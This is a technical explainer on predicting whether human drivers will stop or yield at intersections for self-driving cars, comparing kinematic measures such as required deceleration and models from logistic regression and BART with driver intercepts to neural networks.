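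Resetting the label makes forecasts very close to the centre easier. At the 1-metre mark, the outcome is 1 exactly when the car's speed there is at most 1 metre per second. That speed is one of the model's inputs, so a perfect forecast at this mark follows from the definition and doesn't show that the model can predict a stop in advance. Forecasts at other marks near the centre are also easier, though to a lesser degree, because many of the cars labelled 1 have already nearly stopped. Forecasts at 20 to 40 metres test the method better, since the self-driving car can still act on them.

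### Six metres of speed in three numbers

After converting the recordings and labelling each metre, Tan and colleagues chose a moving window of six metres for the car's past speeds. When the car is 20 metres from the centre, the model uses its speeds at 25, 24, 23, 22, 21 and 20 metres. The window shifts by one metre each time the car advances a metre.

They compared windows of 3 to 50 metres by cross-validation, splitting the turns into ten parts and testing the model on each part after fitting it on the other nine. Windows of 11 metres or more did worse than the shorter ones at every distance. A six-metre window did better than windows of three to five metres when the car was more than 30 metres away, and better than windows of seven to ten metres when it was nearer. A window of fixed length covers more time as the car slows. Six metres takes about 0.6 seconds to cover at 10.5 metres per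 second, the average speed in these turns, and three seconds at 2 metres per second.

Six neighbouring speeds are nearly identical, so the researchers reduced them with principal components analysis, which replaces overlapping measurements with a few weighted sums called components. The first component's weights make it vary as much as possible from car to car. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

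The six weights for the first component were all between about 0.165 and 0.167, close to one-sixth, so this component is almost exactly the car's average speed over the window. For the second, the weights changed linearly across the window, with opposite signs at the two ends. The component therefore compares later speeds with earlier ones and behaves like acceleration. A car that holds 8 metres per second through the window and one that slows from 8.6 to 7.4 have the same average speed but different acceleration components. Tan and colleagues did not interpret the third component, but for smooth curves like these it commonly reflects bending, which here would mean a change in how hard the driver is braking.

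The table gives the share of the variation in the six speeds that each component explains, at four points on the approach.

| Metres from the centre | Average speed | Acceleration | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 90 | 99.79% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| 70 to 65 | 99.78% | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| 45 to 40 | 99.62% | 0.34% | 0.02% |
| 20 to 15 | 99.23% | 0.69% | 0.05% |

Tan and colleagues decided which components to keep by testing how much each one improved the forecasts. The first two brought very large gains and the third a substantial one, while a fourth and fifth added nothing. Average speed alone explains over 99 per cent of the variation because cars differ far more in speed than in how hard they are braking, but a small difference in braking can separate a driver who is stopping from one who is not.

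Using the car's whole speed history from 100 metres onwards was less accurate than using the six-metre window, and combining the two did not help. The researchers concluded that older speeds mostly add noise. Accuracy also fell when the model received the six raw speeds instead of the three components calculated from them, and the researchers suspected noise there too. The type of model may also have contributed, because it consists of decision trees, which split the data on one measurement at a time. A tree can test directly whether the acceleration component is below some value, but with six raw speeds it needs many splits to approximate the difference between the first and the last.

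Replacing the first two components with ordinary speed and acceleration made the forecasts substantially worse, which is surprising because the two pairs correspond closely. Measurement noise is a plausible explanation. Acceleration calculated from neighbouring readings exaggerates small errors in speed, whereas the acceleration component uses all six speeds, which averages out some of the error.

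### Time, braking and speed at the line

The components describe how a car has been moving, but not where it would have to stop. Three simple physical measures relate its motion to that stopping point. A car might, for example, be 30 metres from the stop line and travelling at 12 metres per second.

Time to intersection is distance divided by speed, *d*/*v*, which here gives 2.5 seconds. Like time to collision, it assumes a steady speed, so it is too short for a braking car.

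Required deceleration is the braking rate needed to stop at the line, *v*²/2*d*. For a car travelling at 12 metres per second, 30 metres from the line, it is 144/60, or 2.4 metres per second squared. It also equals the speed divided by twice the time to intersection, so two cars that are both 2.5 seconds from the line can need different braking rates. A car travelling at 6 metres per second, also 2.5 seconds away, would need only 1.2 metres per second squared.

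Neither measure uses the braking that the driver is actually doing. In 2014 Klingelschmitt, Platho and colleagues, in *Combining Behavior and Situation Information for Reliably Estimating Multiple Intentions*, proposed one that does, which they called the anticipated velocity at the stop line. If the car keeps its present acceleration *a*, which is negative when braking, its speed on reaching the line after time *t* is *v* + *at*. The time *t* is the solution of *d* = *vt* + ½*at*². Eliminating *t* gives:

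(speed at the line)² = *v*² + 2*da*

If a car brakes hard enough to stop before the line, the right-hand side is negative and has no real square root. Klingelschmitt and colleagues avoided this problem by using *v*² + 2*da* itself as the measure. Despite its name, the measure is a squared speed, and a negative value means that the car will stop short of the line. The table shows the calculation for the car at 30 metres.

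| Braking now (m/s²) | *v*² + 2*da* (m²/s²) | Result if the braking stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | Crosses the line at 12 m/s |
| 1.5 | 54 | Crosses the line at about 7.3 m/s |
| 2.4 | 0 | Stops at the line |
| 3.0 | −36 | Stops 6 m before the line |

The measure also equals 2*d* times the difference between the required deceleration and the actual one. When the driver brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, the deceleration is 0.9 less than required, so the measure is 60 × 0.9 = 54.

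Klingelschmitt and colleagues devised the measure because the usual ones, speed and acceleration, did not separate the manoeuvres well. They recorded two drivers on 37 approaches to seven urban intersections. Between 15 and 20 metres from the line, where a forecast still leaves time to react, speeds before right turns overlapped with speeds before going straight or stopping for a red light. Acceleration was so noisy that they had to smooth it over 20 readings, and it still separated the groups less well than speed did.

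They then compared the two sets of measures on a simpler task, telling right turns from straight crossings two seconds before the line. Distance and *v*² + 2*da* together did much better than distance, speed and acceleration. They used logistic regression, which adds up its weighted inputs, so it cannot use the product of distance and acceleration unless that product is supplied as an input. A more flexible model might learn the combination itself and gain less from being given it. The comparison also used only 20 approaches, 14 of them right turns, and the researchers wanted more data before generalising.

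For the Michigan forecasts, the researchers repeated the analysis at each metre, so they always compared cars at the same distance from the line. At a given distance, the faster car always has the shorter time to intersection and the higher required deceleration, so average speed already ranks the cars in the same order. These physical measures become more useful when a model has to compare cars at different distances.

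### Braking for a yellow light

In a German road test, Khoshkdahan and colleagues varied the car's speed and its distance from the light when the light turned yellow, so their data allow a comparison of the physical measures. Their main analysis estimated each predictor's average effect on the probability of going, and required deceleration had the largest effect.

Drivers who stopped needed, on average, a deceleration of 1.99 metres per second squared when the light turned yellow, and a fifth of them needed between 2.58 and 4.15. The hesitation region, where the fitted probability of going is between 40 and 60 per cent, lay mostly between about 2 and 4. Most drivers stopped if they needed less than this and went through if they needed more. The car in the earlier example, which needs 2.4, would be towards the lower end of this region.

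Drivers far from the light when it turned yellow switched from stopping to going once the braking needed to stop reached about 3 to 4 metres per second squared. Drivers close to the light switched at about 2 to 3. Reaction time would account for at least part of this difference. A driver 20 metres away at 11 metres per second needs to brake at 3 metres per second squared if braking starts at once, but at 6.7 after a one-second reaction, which leaves only 9 metres. A driver 60 metres away at 19 metres per second also needs 3 at first, but only 4.4 after the same reaction time. The near driver therefore has good reason to go through at a lower calculated value.

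The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict the decision from different measurements. Using only time to intersection, it was right in 91.1 per cent of test runs, against 84.1 per cent using only required deceleration. On drivers it had not been trained on, the two measurements were about equally accurate, at 83.2 and 83.9 per cent. Speed and required deceleration together gave the highest accuracy in both tests, at 92.4 and 87.9 per cent.

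The results disagree partly because speed and distance exactly determine both required deceleration and time to intersection. Any ranking of the measures' separate effects therefore depends on how the statistical model divides their shared effect. In practice, a model needs some measure of braking effort and some measure of speed or time, and it matters less which ones.

Self-driving software can divide stopping from going more sharply than people do. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* sorted each decision at a yellow light by the time left to the stop line, and counted a decision to stop as normal if it required deceleration of less than 3.0 metres per second squared. Autoware.Universe stopped whenever it had at least 1.93 seconds and went through whenever it had 1.64 or less, so the two ranges did not overlap. Speed can also be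 a late cue. When the light turned yellow six seconds or more before the line, the software did not start braking until it was about five seconds away, so its speed before then did not indicate that it would stop.

### Turning, following or stopping

A car that slows down near an intersection may be stopping, preparing to turn or following a slower vehicle. The car in the earlier example is 30 metres from the line, travelling at 12 metres per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. At that rate it will reach the line at 7.3 metres per second, a reasonable speed for entering a gentle turn. But the driver may instead be matching the speed of a bus ahead, or braking lightly at first and about to brake harder to stop.

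Watching for longer helps with the last possibility. If the braking stays at 1.5 metres per second squared, the car is still doing 9.9 metres per second with 15 metres left, and the required deceleration has risen from 2.4 to 3.3. With 10 metres left it is 4.2. Each metre without harder braking makes a stop less likely but leaves the self-driving car less time to respond.

A speed record alone is even less help in separating a driver who is following another car from one who is stopping. In 2013 Liebner, Klanner and colleagues, in *Velocity-based Driver Intent Inference at Urban Intersections*, tackled this with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula long used to simulate how drivers follow each other:

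acceleration = *A*[1 − (*v*/*u*)⁴ − (*g*\*/*g*)²]

Here *A* is the driver's maximum acceleration, *u* is the driver's desired speed, and *g* is the gap to the vehicle in front. The desired gap *g*\* grows with the driver's speed *v* and the closing speed Δ*v*. Liebner and colleagues set it to 2 metres, plus the distance travelled in 0.8 seconds, plus *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*AB*)), where *B* is a comfortable braking rate of 3 metres per second squared.

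Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 metres per second, wants to do 14, and has an *A* of 2. A van 25 metres ahead is moving at the same speed. The desired gap is 10 metres, and the formula gives an acceleration of about 1.2 metres per second squared. If the van is standing still, the desired gap rises to about 30 metres and the driver brakes at about 1.5. Liebner and colleagues simulated a stop at a red light the same way, placing an imaginary stationary obstacle at the stop line and removing it once the car had come to rest. The simulated speeds closely matched recorded stops. The formula therefore gives the same braking for a stationary van and for a red light at the same distance. Software that knows the gap to the van and the driver's speed can work out how much of the braking is due to the van.

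They applied this to 165 right turns and 80 straight crossings by four drivers at a single intersection. The speeds of the two groups differed clearly only from 20 to 30 metres along the measured path, past the stop line at 16 metres. For drivers who turned right and then stopped for the pedestrian crossing, the stop became predictable only from about 35 metres. A self-driving car that relied on speed to predict what another driver would do at such a junction would often find out only after that driver had entered.

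### The surroundings as evidence

At traffic lights, the colour of the light is the most direct clue to why a car is slowing, because it can explain the slowing before the car's speed does. Klingelschmitt and colleagues added the colour of the light, and the distance and speed of any vehicle ahead, to their speed-based measures to separate drivers going straight, turning right, stopping for a red light and following another car. Their system was right on 34 of the 37 approaches when forecasting an estimated 1.5 seconds before the line. It recognised all 13 stops at a red light but only two of the four cases of following, and took the other two for right turns. Four cases are too few to estimate how often it would make this mistake. The researchers labelled the colour of the light by hand from video, so the test left out the errors that a camera system would make.

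Turn signals help distinguish a turning car from a stopping one, but they are unreliable. Liebner and colleagues cite a study by the motoring association Auto Club Europa in which drivers signalled in only 80 per cent of turns. Drivers may also signal and then go straight on, often where two right turns lie close together and the driver means to take the later one. Radar and lidar cannot detect turn signals, so the self-driving car needs a camera with a clear view of the lamp.

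The oncoming gap matters most in case A, where the self-driving car is itself the oncoming vehicle and so knows its own distance and speed exactly. At 15 metres per second, it leaves the left-turning driver a gap of two seconds when it is 30 metres from the point where the paths cross, and six seconds when it is 90 metres away. Strelau and Deml (2026) note in *Confident but incomplete* that drivers normally want more than about two seconds to enter an intersection ahead of another vehicle. A driver facing the shorter gap will therefore probably wait, even if their own car's speed does not yet show it.

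This reasoning assumes that the driver has seen the oncoming car. Strelau and Deml had 31 people, mostly young men, approach T-intersections in a driving simulator. Three vehicles arrived at each intersection, and the rule of yielding to the right gave nobody clear priority. Eye-tracking showed that drivers often never looked at one of the other two vehicles during the approach, and most did not find the situation ambiguous. Drivers who went first drove differently from those who stopped, but only when they approached from the left. Which road a driver came from and which vehicle arrived late also affected who went first.

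Strelau and Deml also trained a model to forecast who would go first. Its inputs included speed, acceleration and lane position, summarised over stretches of the approach, the first from 50 to 25 metres out and the last from 15 to 10 metres out. This resembles the Michigan method of organising the record by distance, but it adds the driver's approach road and the distances to the other cars. They present the model as a proof of concept. The simulated cars always braked in the same way and never insisted on going first, so the results may not carry over to real standoffs.

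Pedestrians give a turning driver another reason to stop, often inside the junction after the driver has crossed the line. At the Minnesota crossings, Yang and colleagues recorded factors including the vehicle's speed, the speed limit, the width of the crossing, signs and road markings, nearby parking, and whether drivers coming the other way had yielded. Earlier research that they review found that drivers yield more often when they are going slowly and less often on wide roads, in heavy traffic and at night. Many of these factors are fixed features of the place, so a self-driving car could get them from a map long before the other driver starts to brake. However, it may not see in time for the forecast whether a driver coming the other way has yielded.

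In a 2017 journal paper, Tan and colleagues at Michigan added to their model five characteristics of the road and the vehicle that an observer could see from outside. They scored their forecasts by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of stoppers above non-stoppers. In 2015, using speed alone, they had reached 0.75 at 95 metres from the centre and 0.90 only at 25 metres. With the added characteristics and a term for each driver's personal tendency to stop, they reached 0.84 at 94 metres and 0.90 by 46 metres. A car at the average speed of 10.5 metres per second takes about two seconds to cover the 21 metres between the two points where AUC reached 0.90. Their other 2017 model, which had the personal term but not the five characteristics, scored about 0.78 at 94 metres, so at that distance the characteristics seem to have improved the forecast more than the personal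 term did.

Facts about the driver would be harder to obtain and may not be worth collecting. Tan and colleagues left out age and sex because a self-driving car's sensors are unlikely to detect them. In the German yellow-light test, adding either one to speed and required deceleration made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

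## Fitting a model that gives the probability of a stop

Once researchers have chosen their measurements and labelled each approach, they need a model that turns the measurements into a stop probability. These models range from a weighted sum to neural networks with many thousands of parameters. They differ in what they assume about how speed, braking and distance combine, and a model that assumes less usually needs more recorded approaches to fit well.

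### Logistic regression

Logistic regression makes strong assumptions. It multiplies each measurement *x* by a fixed weight *b*, adds the results, and treats the total as the logarithm of the odds of a stop. If *p* is the stop probability, then

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The odds are the chance of a stop divided by the chance of no stop, so odds of 3 mean a stop probability of 75 per cent. Adding one unit to a measurement multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the other measurements are.

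Yang and colleagues fitted such a model to their Minnesota records of drivers meeting pedestrians. The weight for speed was −0.240 per mile per hour, so each extra mile per hour multiplied the odds of yielding by 0.79. Drivers who yielded averaged 10 miles per hour and the others averaged 27, a difference that lowers the odds of yielding by a factor of about 60. The model reached an AUC of 0.88 on test data. Three more flexible models, a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network, scored between 0.88 and 0.89. Some drivers may already have been braking for the pedestrian when the video captured their speed, and in those cases the models were detecting a yield that had already begun rather than forecasting one.

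The fixed weights in logistic regression work poorly when the effect of one measurement depends on another. Thirty metres from the line, a car at 12 metres per second must brake at 2.4 metres per second squared to stop in time, so braking at 2.5 is enough and braking at 1.5 is not. A car at 6 metres per second needs only 0.6 and will stop at either rate. Logistic regression still adds the same amount to the log-odds of stopping for both cars when braking increases from 1.5 to 2.5. A combined measure such as *v*² + 2*da* avoids this problem, but the modeller has to work it out beforehand.

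A single weight also means that the predicted probability can only rise or only fall as a measurement increases. In the Minnesota data, drivers yielded in 75 per cent of encounters where an oncoming driver had yielded, 3 per cent where the oncoming driver had not, and 45 per cent where there was no oncoming vehicle. Yet the fitted weight for this variable was negative, which seems to imply that drivers were less likely to yield when an oncoming driver did. Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the influence of other variables. The numbering of the categories may be a simpler explanation. If the researchers used 0 for no oncoming vehicle, 1 for yielded and 2 for did not yield, a straight line fitted to the three rates would slope downwards and miss the peak in the middle.

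### Two classifiers from MIT

In 2011, Aoude and colleagues at MIT built two classifiers that do not use the straight-line assumption. They separate the red-light violators at Peppers Ferry from the drivers who stopped, which amounts to forecasting whether a driver will stop. Predicting that a violator will stop counts as a false stop, and flagging a driver who stops as a violator counts as a missed stop.

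One classifier starts with a support vector machine, which treats each training example as a point whose coordinates are the measurements. It finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between drivers who stopped and drivers who didn't. The MIT version measures the similarity of two points with a bell-shaped function of the distance between them, which allows a curved boundary. Its inputs are the average and variance of the car's speed, acceleration and distance to the intersection over the last four readings.

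The classifier labels the car "violator" or "compliant" ten times a second. The label may flip from one reading to the next, so a Bayesian filter combines the labels into a running probability. The filter gives older labels less weight as the car gets closer, using the discount factor 1 − *B*·exp(−0.05*d*) at distance *d* in metres. With *B* at 0.25, the factor is almost 1 at 100 metres and 0.85 at 10 metres. The filter estimates the probability that the next label will be "violator", which would match the true chance of a violation only if the labels were reliable.

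The other classifier uses hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model assumes that a few unobserved states, which here might correspond to cruising or firm braking, generate a sequence of readings. Each state has a typical range for every measurement and probabilities of moving to other states. Aoude and colleagues fitted one model to compliant drivers and another to violators, using distance, speed, acceleration, estimated arrival time and required deceleration. For a new driver, they calculated how probable the last second of readings was under each model and compared the two.

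Both classifiers make their final prediction when the car is 1.6 seconds or 10 metres from the intersection, whichever comes first. The table shows some of the results at different settings.

| Classifier | Violators caught | Compliant drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with filter | 74.4% | 5.1% |
| Support vector machine with filter | 84.7% | 7.1% |
| Support vector machine with filter | 89.8% | 11.2% |
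| Pair of hidden Markov models | 67.7% | 9.0% |
| Pair of hidden Markov models | 94.6% | 11.2% |
| Pair of hidden Markov models | 97.9% | 16.9% |

At its middle setting, the support vector machine classified 15.3 per cent of the drivers who ran the light as likely to stop, and a self-driving car relying on these forecasts would have wrongly planned for them to do so. The hidden Markov models identified more violators when the researchers accepted a false alarm rate above 10 per cent.

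These figures come from only 400 approaches, with four-fold cross-validation. The hidden Markov model percentages all match fractions of 93 violators and 89 compliant drivers, so classifying one driver differently would probably change a result by about a percentage point. Aoude and colleagues chose the inputs and settings by trying several and keeping the best. If they judged these on the same 400 approaches, the results are somewhat optimistic. Their follow-up, Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2012), *Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections and Validation on Large Naturalistic Data Set*, reports significant improvements over three traditional methods.

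The late decision point makes the task easier, because most drivers who mean to stop have begun braking by then. With 1.6 seconds remaining, a car at 15 metres per second is 24 metres from the line, and a driver who has not yet braked would need to decelerate at 4.7 metres per second squared to stop. The team chose this point to leave a driver time to react to a warning, and it suits that purpose. But a self-driving car waiting to turn left in case B needs about four seconds to clear the oncoming lane, so the prediction comes too late to justify starting the turn.

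A planner that weighs the harm of a crash against the delay of waiting needs a probability that the other driver will stop, and neither classifier produces a usable one. If the two hidden Markov models described drivers correctly and violators were as common as compliant drivers, the natural rule would be to choose whichever model made the readings more probable. At the setting that caught 94.6 per cent of violators, however, the classifier flagged a driver only if the violator model made the readings more than *e*²⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the compliant model did. Ratios of that size show that the models fit real driving poorly, even though comparing them still ranks drivers well.

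### Bayesian additive regression trees

The Michigan researchers used Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that gives a probability directly and makes few assumptions about how the measurements combine. Chipman, George and McCulloch published BART in 2010. *Bayesian additive regression trees and the General BART model* (Tan and Roy, 2019) explains the method and uses the left-turn data as one of its examples.

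A regression tree is a series of yes-or-no splits that ends in a number. A tree for cars 50 metres from the centre might first give +0.15 to those with an average speed below 9 metres per second. It might then split the faster cars into those that are slowing, which get +0.10, and the rest, which get −0.12. Because the second split applies only to the faster cars, the effect of braking depends on speed, which logistic regression cannot represent without an added interaction term.

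A single tree gives the same value to every car in a group, and that value jumps at each boundary between groups. BART therefore adds up the values from many trees, usually 200, whose boundaries fall in different places. The total, *G*, changes in many small steps that can follow a smooth curve. When Tan and Roy tested BART on artificial data generated from a complicated known formula, the forecasts from one tree were far from the true values, those from 50 trees were much closer, and adding more trees changed little.

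*G* can be any number, so BART needs a probit link to turn it into a probability:

stop probability = Φ(*G*)

Here Φ(*G*) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *G*. A *G* of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 84 per cent and −1 gives 16 per cent. The model can be read as giving each driver a hidden propensity to stop, equal to *G* plus a random draw from the same curve, which has a variance of 1. The driver stops if the total is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(*G*).

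**Keeping each tree small.** Two hundred large trees could memorise the training data, including its chance patterns. To limit this, BART uses priors, which are probabilities assigned to possible trees before the model uses any data. The chance that a group at depth *d* splits further is 0.95/(1 + *d*)², which is 95 per cent at the top of the tree, 24 per cent one level down and 11 per cent at the next. Under this prior, about 55 per cent of trees have exactly one split and 28 per cent have two.

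Another prior keeps the numbers at the ends of the trees small. With 200 trees, each number comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3/(2√200), or about 0.11. A contribution of that size would raise a forecast of 50 per cent to only 54. The sum of all 200 has a standard deviation of 1.5, so *G* falls between −3 and 3 about 95 per cent of the time, which corresponds to stop probabilities from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent.

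**Fitting by repeated sampling.** No formula gives the best set of 200 trees, and BART does not look for a single best set. It begins with trees that have no splits and repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. For every recorded turn, draw a hidden propensity from the bell curve around the current *G*, keeping it above zero if the driver stopped and below zero if not.
2. Take one tree and subtract the contributions of the other 199 from the hidden propensities. The remainder is what this tree has to explain.
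3. Propose a small change to the tree, such as adding or removing a split. Accept it with a probability that depends on how well the new tree explains the remainder and how plausible the prior makes it.
4. Draw new numbers for the ends of the tree, then go back to step 2 for the next tree until all 200 have had their turn.

In step 4, the prior has the most effect on small groups. If the average remainder in a group of ten turns is 0.5, the new number centres on about 0.05, because ten turns are weak evidence against a prior that favours zero. With a thousand turns and the same average, it centres on about 0.46.

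The early rounds still reflect the starting point, so researchers discard them. In their simulations, Tan and colleagues discarded 1,000 rounds and kept 5,000. Each remaining round gives one stop probability for a new car. The average of these probabilities is the forecast, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. If 95 per cent of the rounds give a probability between 55 and 80 per cent, the data have not determined it very precisely.

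The Michigan forecasts come from 94 separate BART models, one for each metre from 94 metres to 1 metre before the centre of the intersection. Each model uses each turn only once, which avoids treating repeated readings from the same turn as independent evidence. But neighbouring models share no information, so a car's predicted stop probability may jump from one metre to the next when its speed has barely changed.

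### How much the trees gained

BART predicts stops modestly better than simpler models. In 2015, Tan and colleagues compared it with ordinary logistic regression and with a version that replaced the straight lines with cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. BART had the higher AUC profile along the approach. Tan and Roy later ran a ten-fold cross-validation on the turns at 50 metres from the centre, where BART averaged an AUC of 0.81, logistic regression 0.79 and a random forest 0.78. (A random forest also combines many trees, but it grows each one separately on a random sample of the data and averages their answers.) Tan and Roy call BART much better than the other two, but a gain of 0.02 over logistic regression is small. The three inputs mostly describe average speed and braking, so a flexible model has few complicated patterns to find.

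The researchers also tried Super Learner, an ensemble that combines the forecasts of several models, here including BART, logistic regression and a method that copies the outcomes of the most similar past turns. In 2015 it ranked drivers somewhat better than BART, but the advantage varied greatly with distance from the intersection and vanished at some points. The 2017 paper describes the two as similarly accurate but BART as far more stable, which matters to a planner that receives a new forecast at every metre. BART was also easier to extend, which the group needed to do because its data contained repeated observations of the same 108 drivers.

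### A personal tendency to stop

Ordinary BART treats 1,823 left turns as if 1,823 different people had made them. The Michigan group's 2017 model adds a random intercept, a number *a* for each driver that raises or lowers all of that driver's forecasts:

stop probability = Φ(*G* + *a*)

The model assumes that the values of *a* follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and it estimates τ² along with the trees. In each round it subtracts the drivers' current intercepts from the hidden propensities, updates the trees as usual, and then draws new intercepts based on what the trees leave unexplained.

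Tan and colleagues found that differences between drivers accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the latent variation that the speeds did not explain, and this share stayed fairly steady along the whole approach. The share is τ²/(τ² + 1), where the 1 is the variance of the random amount in each hidden propensity. A share of 14 per cent means a τ of about 0.4. If the forecast from the speeds alone is 50 per cent, it rises to about 66 per cent for a driver one standard deviation above average and falls to about 34 per cent for a driver one standard deviation below.

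Roads may account for part of a driver's intercept, *a*, which the researchers call a habit. A driver whose daily left turn is at a stop sign will stop more often than her speed at 94 metres suggests, and her fitted intercept will include the difference. It might be average if she lived on another street.

Including the random intercepts raised the AUC at 94 metres from about 0.74 to 0.78. The gain shrank as the cars came closer and their speeds became more informative. A logistic regression with random intercepts did about as well as BART without them. In the 2018 journal version, Tan and colleagues also compared their model with a BART adjusted for driver-level effects in another way, and again reported that their model did substantially better.

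The intercept also makes the model's uncertainty intervals more accurate. Tan and colleagues simulated 100 drivers with 20 yes-or-no outcomes each and a τ of 0.5, which is close to the Michigan situation. Ordinary BART's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 75 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the model with intercepts. But with 50 simulated drivers and only five outcomes each, the intercepts did not improve the AUC.

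### What the intercept is worth for a stranger

A self-driving car usually meets a driver it has never seen. It has no estimate of that driver's *a*, so the best it can do is average over the values *a* might take.

The average has a simple form. The stranger's hidden propensity is *G* plus *a* plus the random amount. The last two are independent bell-curve quantities with variances τ² and 1, so their sum follows a bell curve with variance 1 + τ². The chance that the total is above zero is

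stop probability for a stranger = Φ(*G*/√(1 + τ²))

The formula divides every stranger's *G* by the same constant, about 1.08 if τ is 0.4, so ranking strangers by stop probability gives the same order as ranking them by *G*. AUC depends only on the ranking, so the random intercept can improve the AUC for strangers only if including it during fitting led to better trees.

There is little sign that it did. Suppose that *G* varies from turn to turn along a bell curve and that half the drivers stop (45 per cent did). The AUC then depends only on *r*, the correlation between the forecast score and the hidden propensity:

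AUC = ½ + (2/π) arcsin(*r*/√2)

An AUC of 0.74 corresponds to an *r* of 0.52. If the trees stayed the same and the model included every driver's exact intercept, with τ² at 0.16, *r* would rise to 0.61 and the AUC to 0.78, which is the full improvement the Michigan group reported. By this rough calculation, the gain came from the driver intercepts, and the AUC for a driver with no previous data would still be about 0.74.

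The reported figure also seems to come from the wrong kind of test for this question. Tan and colleagues describe cross-validation for choosing the six-metre window of speeds, but they don't describe testing the final models on drivers left out of the fit. If they scored the models on the same turns they used to estimate the intercepts, each driver's *a* already contained some information about the outcomes it was helping to predict. Testing on new turns by the same 108 people would remove that advantage, and would be the right test for a car that can recognise drivers it already has data on. A model for a car that encounters unfamiliar drivers should be tested on people whose turns were not used in the fitting.

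The formula does affect the probabilities. If *G* is 2, ignoring the uncertainty in the intercept gives a stop probability of Φ(2), or 97.7 per cent, while averaging over the intercept gives 96.8 per cent. Averaging therefore raises the chance that the driver will not stop from 2.3 to 3.2 per cent, an increase of about two-fifths.

The small neural network in the German yellow-light experiment was between four and five percentage points less accurate on drivers it had not been trained on. Strelau and Deml fitted a random forest to 22 people's approaches in their driving simulator and tested it on nine others. It was right in 91 per cent of 149 trials, compared with 83 per cent for forecasting a stop every time. It correctly classified all 123 stops but only 12 of the 26 approaches in which the person drove through first. When it forecast a stop, the person drove through first about one time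 in ten.

The researchers had reduced this bias towards the common outcome by oversampling the rarer one until half of the drivers in the training data went first. In the simulator, 17 per cent did, so any probabilities from a model trained on this data need correcting before a planner can use them.

### Learning about the place, or about the person

*Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* fits a logistic regression for full stops to 2,596 approaches by 68 drivers at about 180 intersections with stop signs, with one random intercept for each driver and another for each intersection. A self-driving car may not know the driver, but its map identifies the intersection, so it can still use that intersection's intercept. A fleet that passes the same intersections every day could estimate these intercepts from the stops it observes.

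Yielding rates can differ greatly from place to place. At the busiest of the Minnesota sites, drivers yielded to pedestrians in 70 per cent of 841 encounters. At two others, they yielded in none of 20 and none of 46. The Michigan model of 2017 had no term for the intersection, so some of the differences between intersections probably ended up in its driver intercepts. Estimating driver and intersection effects together would separate them if enough drivers used more than one intersection.

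Tan and colleagues propose that devices in human-driven cars could transmit information about the driver's propensity to stop, so that a nearby self-driving car could keep the personal part of its forecast. Tan's doctoral thesis, *Novel Applications and Extensions for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART)* (2018), likewise presents the work as a step towards telling nearby vehicles what a driver intends.

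Transmitting a driver's intercept would considerably reduce their privacy. The intercept is a score for the person's driving, and any receiver could store it with the time, the place and the number plate. Insurers and police would find it useful. The car would have to identify which member of a household was driving. The score would also reward the wrong people, because if self-driving cars give way to drivers who rarely stop, a driver gains by having a low score or by tampering with the device to send one.

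The benefit looks small in comparison. At best, the score would raise the AUC from 0.74 to 0.78 at 94 metres, with smaller gains closer in. The road and vehicle characteristics that Tan and colleagues added, all visible from outside, seem to have helped more at that distance. A car could also transmit that its driver is pressing the brake, which is more informative about the next few seconds and reveals less about the driver.

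The self-driving car might instead estimate the driver's intercept by following the same vehicle through several intersections. Each stop is weak evidence, though. With τ² at 0.16, seeing a driver stop once when the forecast was 50 per cent raises the next forecast of that kind to only about 54 per cent. The two vehicles usually part before the car has observed the driver often enough to estimate the intercept well.

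### Recurrent networks, attention and language models

The models described so far need people to summarise a car's approach to the intersection, for instance by reducing its speed over six metres to three numbers. A recurrent neural network instead takes in the measurements one moment at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers, at each step. It learns during training what to keep in memory. The common version, long short-term memory (LSTM), has learned controls that set how much of the old memory to erase and how much of the new measurement to store. A hidden Markov model also carries information forward, but only about which of a few states applies.

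*A Hybrid Approach for Turning Intention Prediction Based on Time Series Forecasting*, from 2020, forecasts a vehicle's movement and then feeds the forecast to a bidirectional LSTM. On public recordings of American traffic, it recognised turns in 94.2 per cent of cases two seconds before they began. Predicting turns differs from predicting stops because a driver may turn with or without waiting first, and because sideways movement helps reveal a turn, while a stop has no equivalent signal.

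Attention is another way to handle a sequence. The network weights each earlier moment by its current relevance and uses the weighted sum, rather than compressing the past into one memory. If a driver lifted off the accelerator 60 metres out and then held a steady speed, the model can still use the earlier moment directly. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, in their 2026 work on yellow lights.

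Whether this flexibility helps depends on the amount of data. In the Michigan data, including older speeds made BART's forecasts worse. A recurrent or attention-based network could learn to ignore them, but it would have to do so from 1,823 turns by 108 people, and such networks usually need far more data. It would also still be hard to predict what an unfamiliar driver will do, because the network's only information about that driver comes from the current approach to the intersection.

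Simpler methods have performed about as well as more complex ones in some comparisons. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making at Intersections in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Ziraldo, Govers and Oliver (2024) recorded whether people in a driving simulator took or yielded priority when they met left-turning hazards. They compared two state-of-the-art models with a time series forest, which summarises short stretches of each measurement and passes the summaries to decision trees. The forest performed comparably, and engineers can see which stretches its decisions rely on. Its inputs combined what a self-driving car's sensors could measure with data that the other vehicle might transmit.

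In 2025, Yang and colleagues instead asked large language models whether a driver would yield to a pedestrian. They did not train the models. Each prompt described the encounter in words and included a photograph of the intersection, guidance on how to reason, two worked examples, and background knowledge. The researchers took most of this background knowledge from their own statistics and logistic regression, so the language models started with the regression's findings, possibly including its doubtful weight for oncoming drivers.

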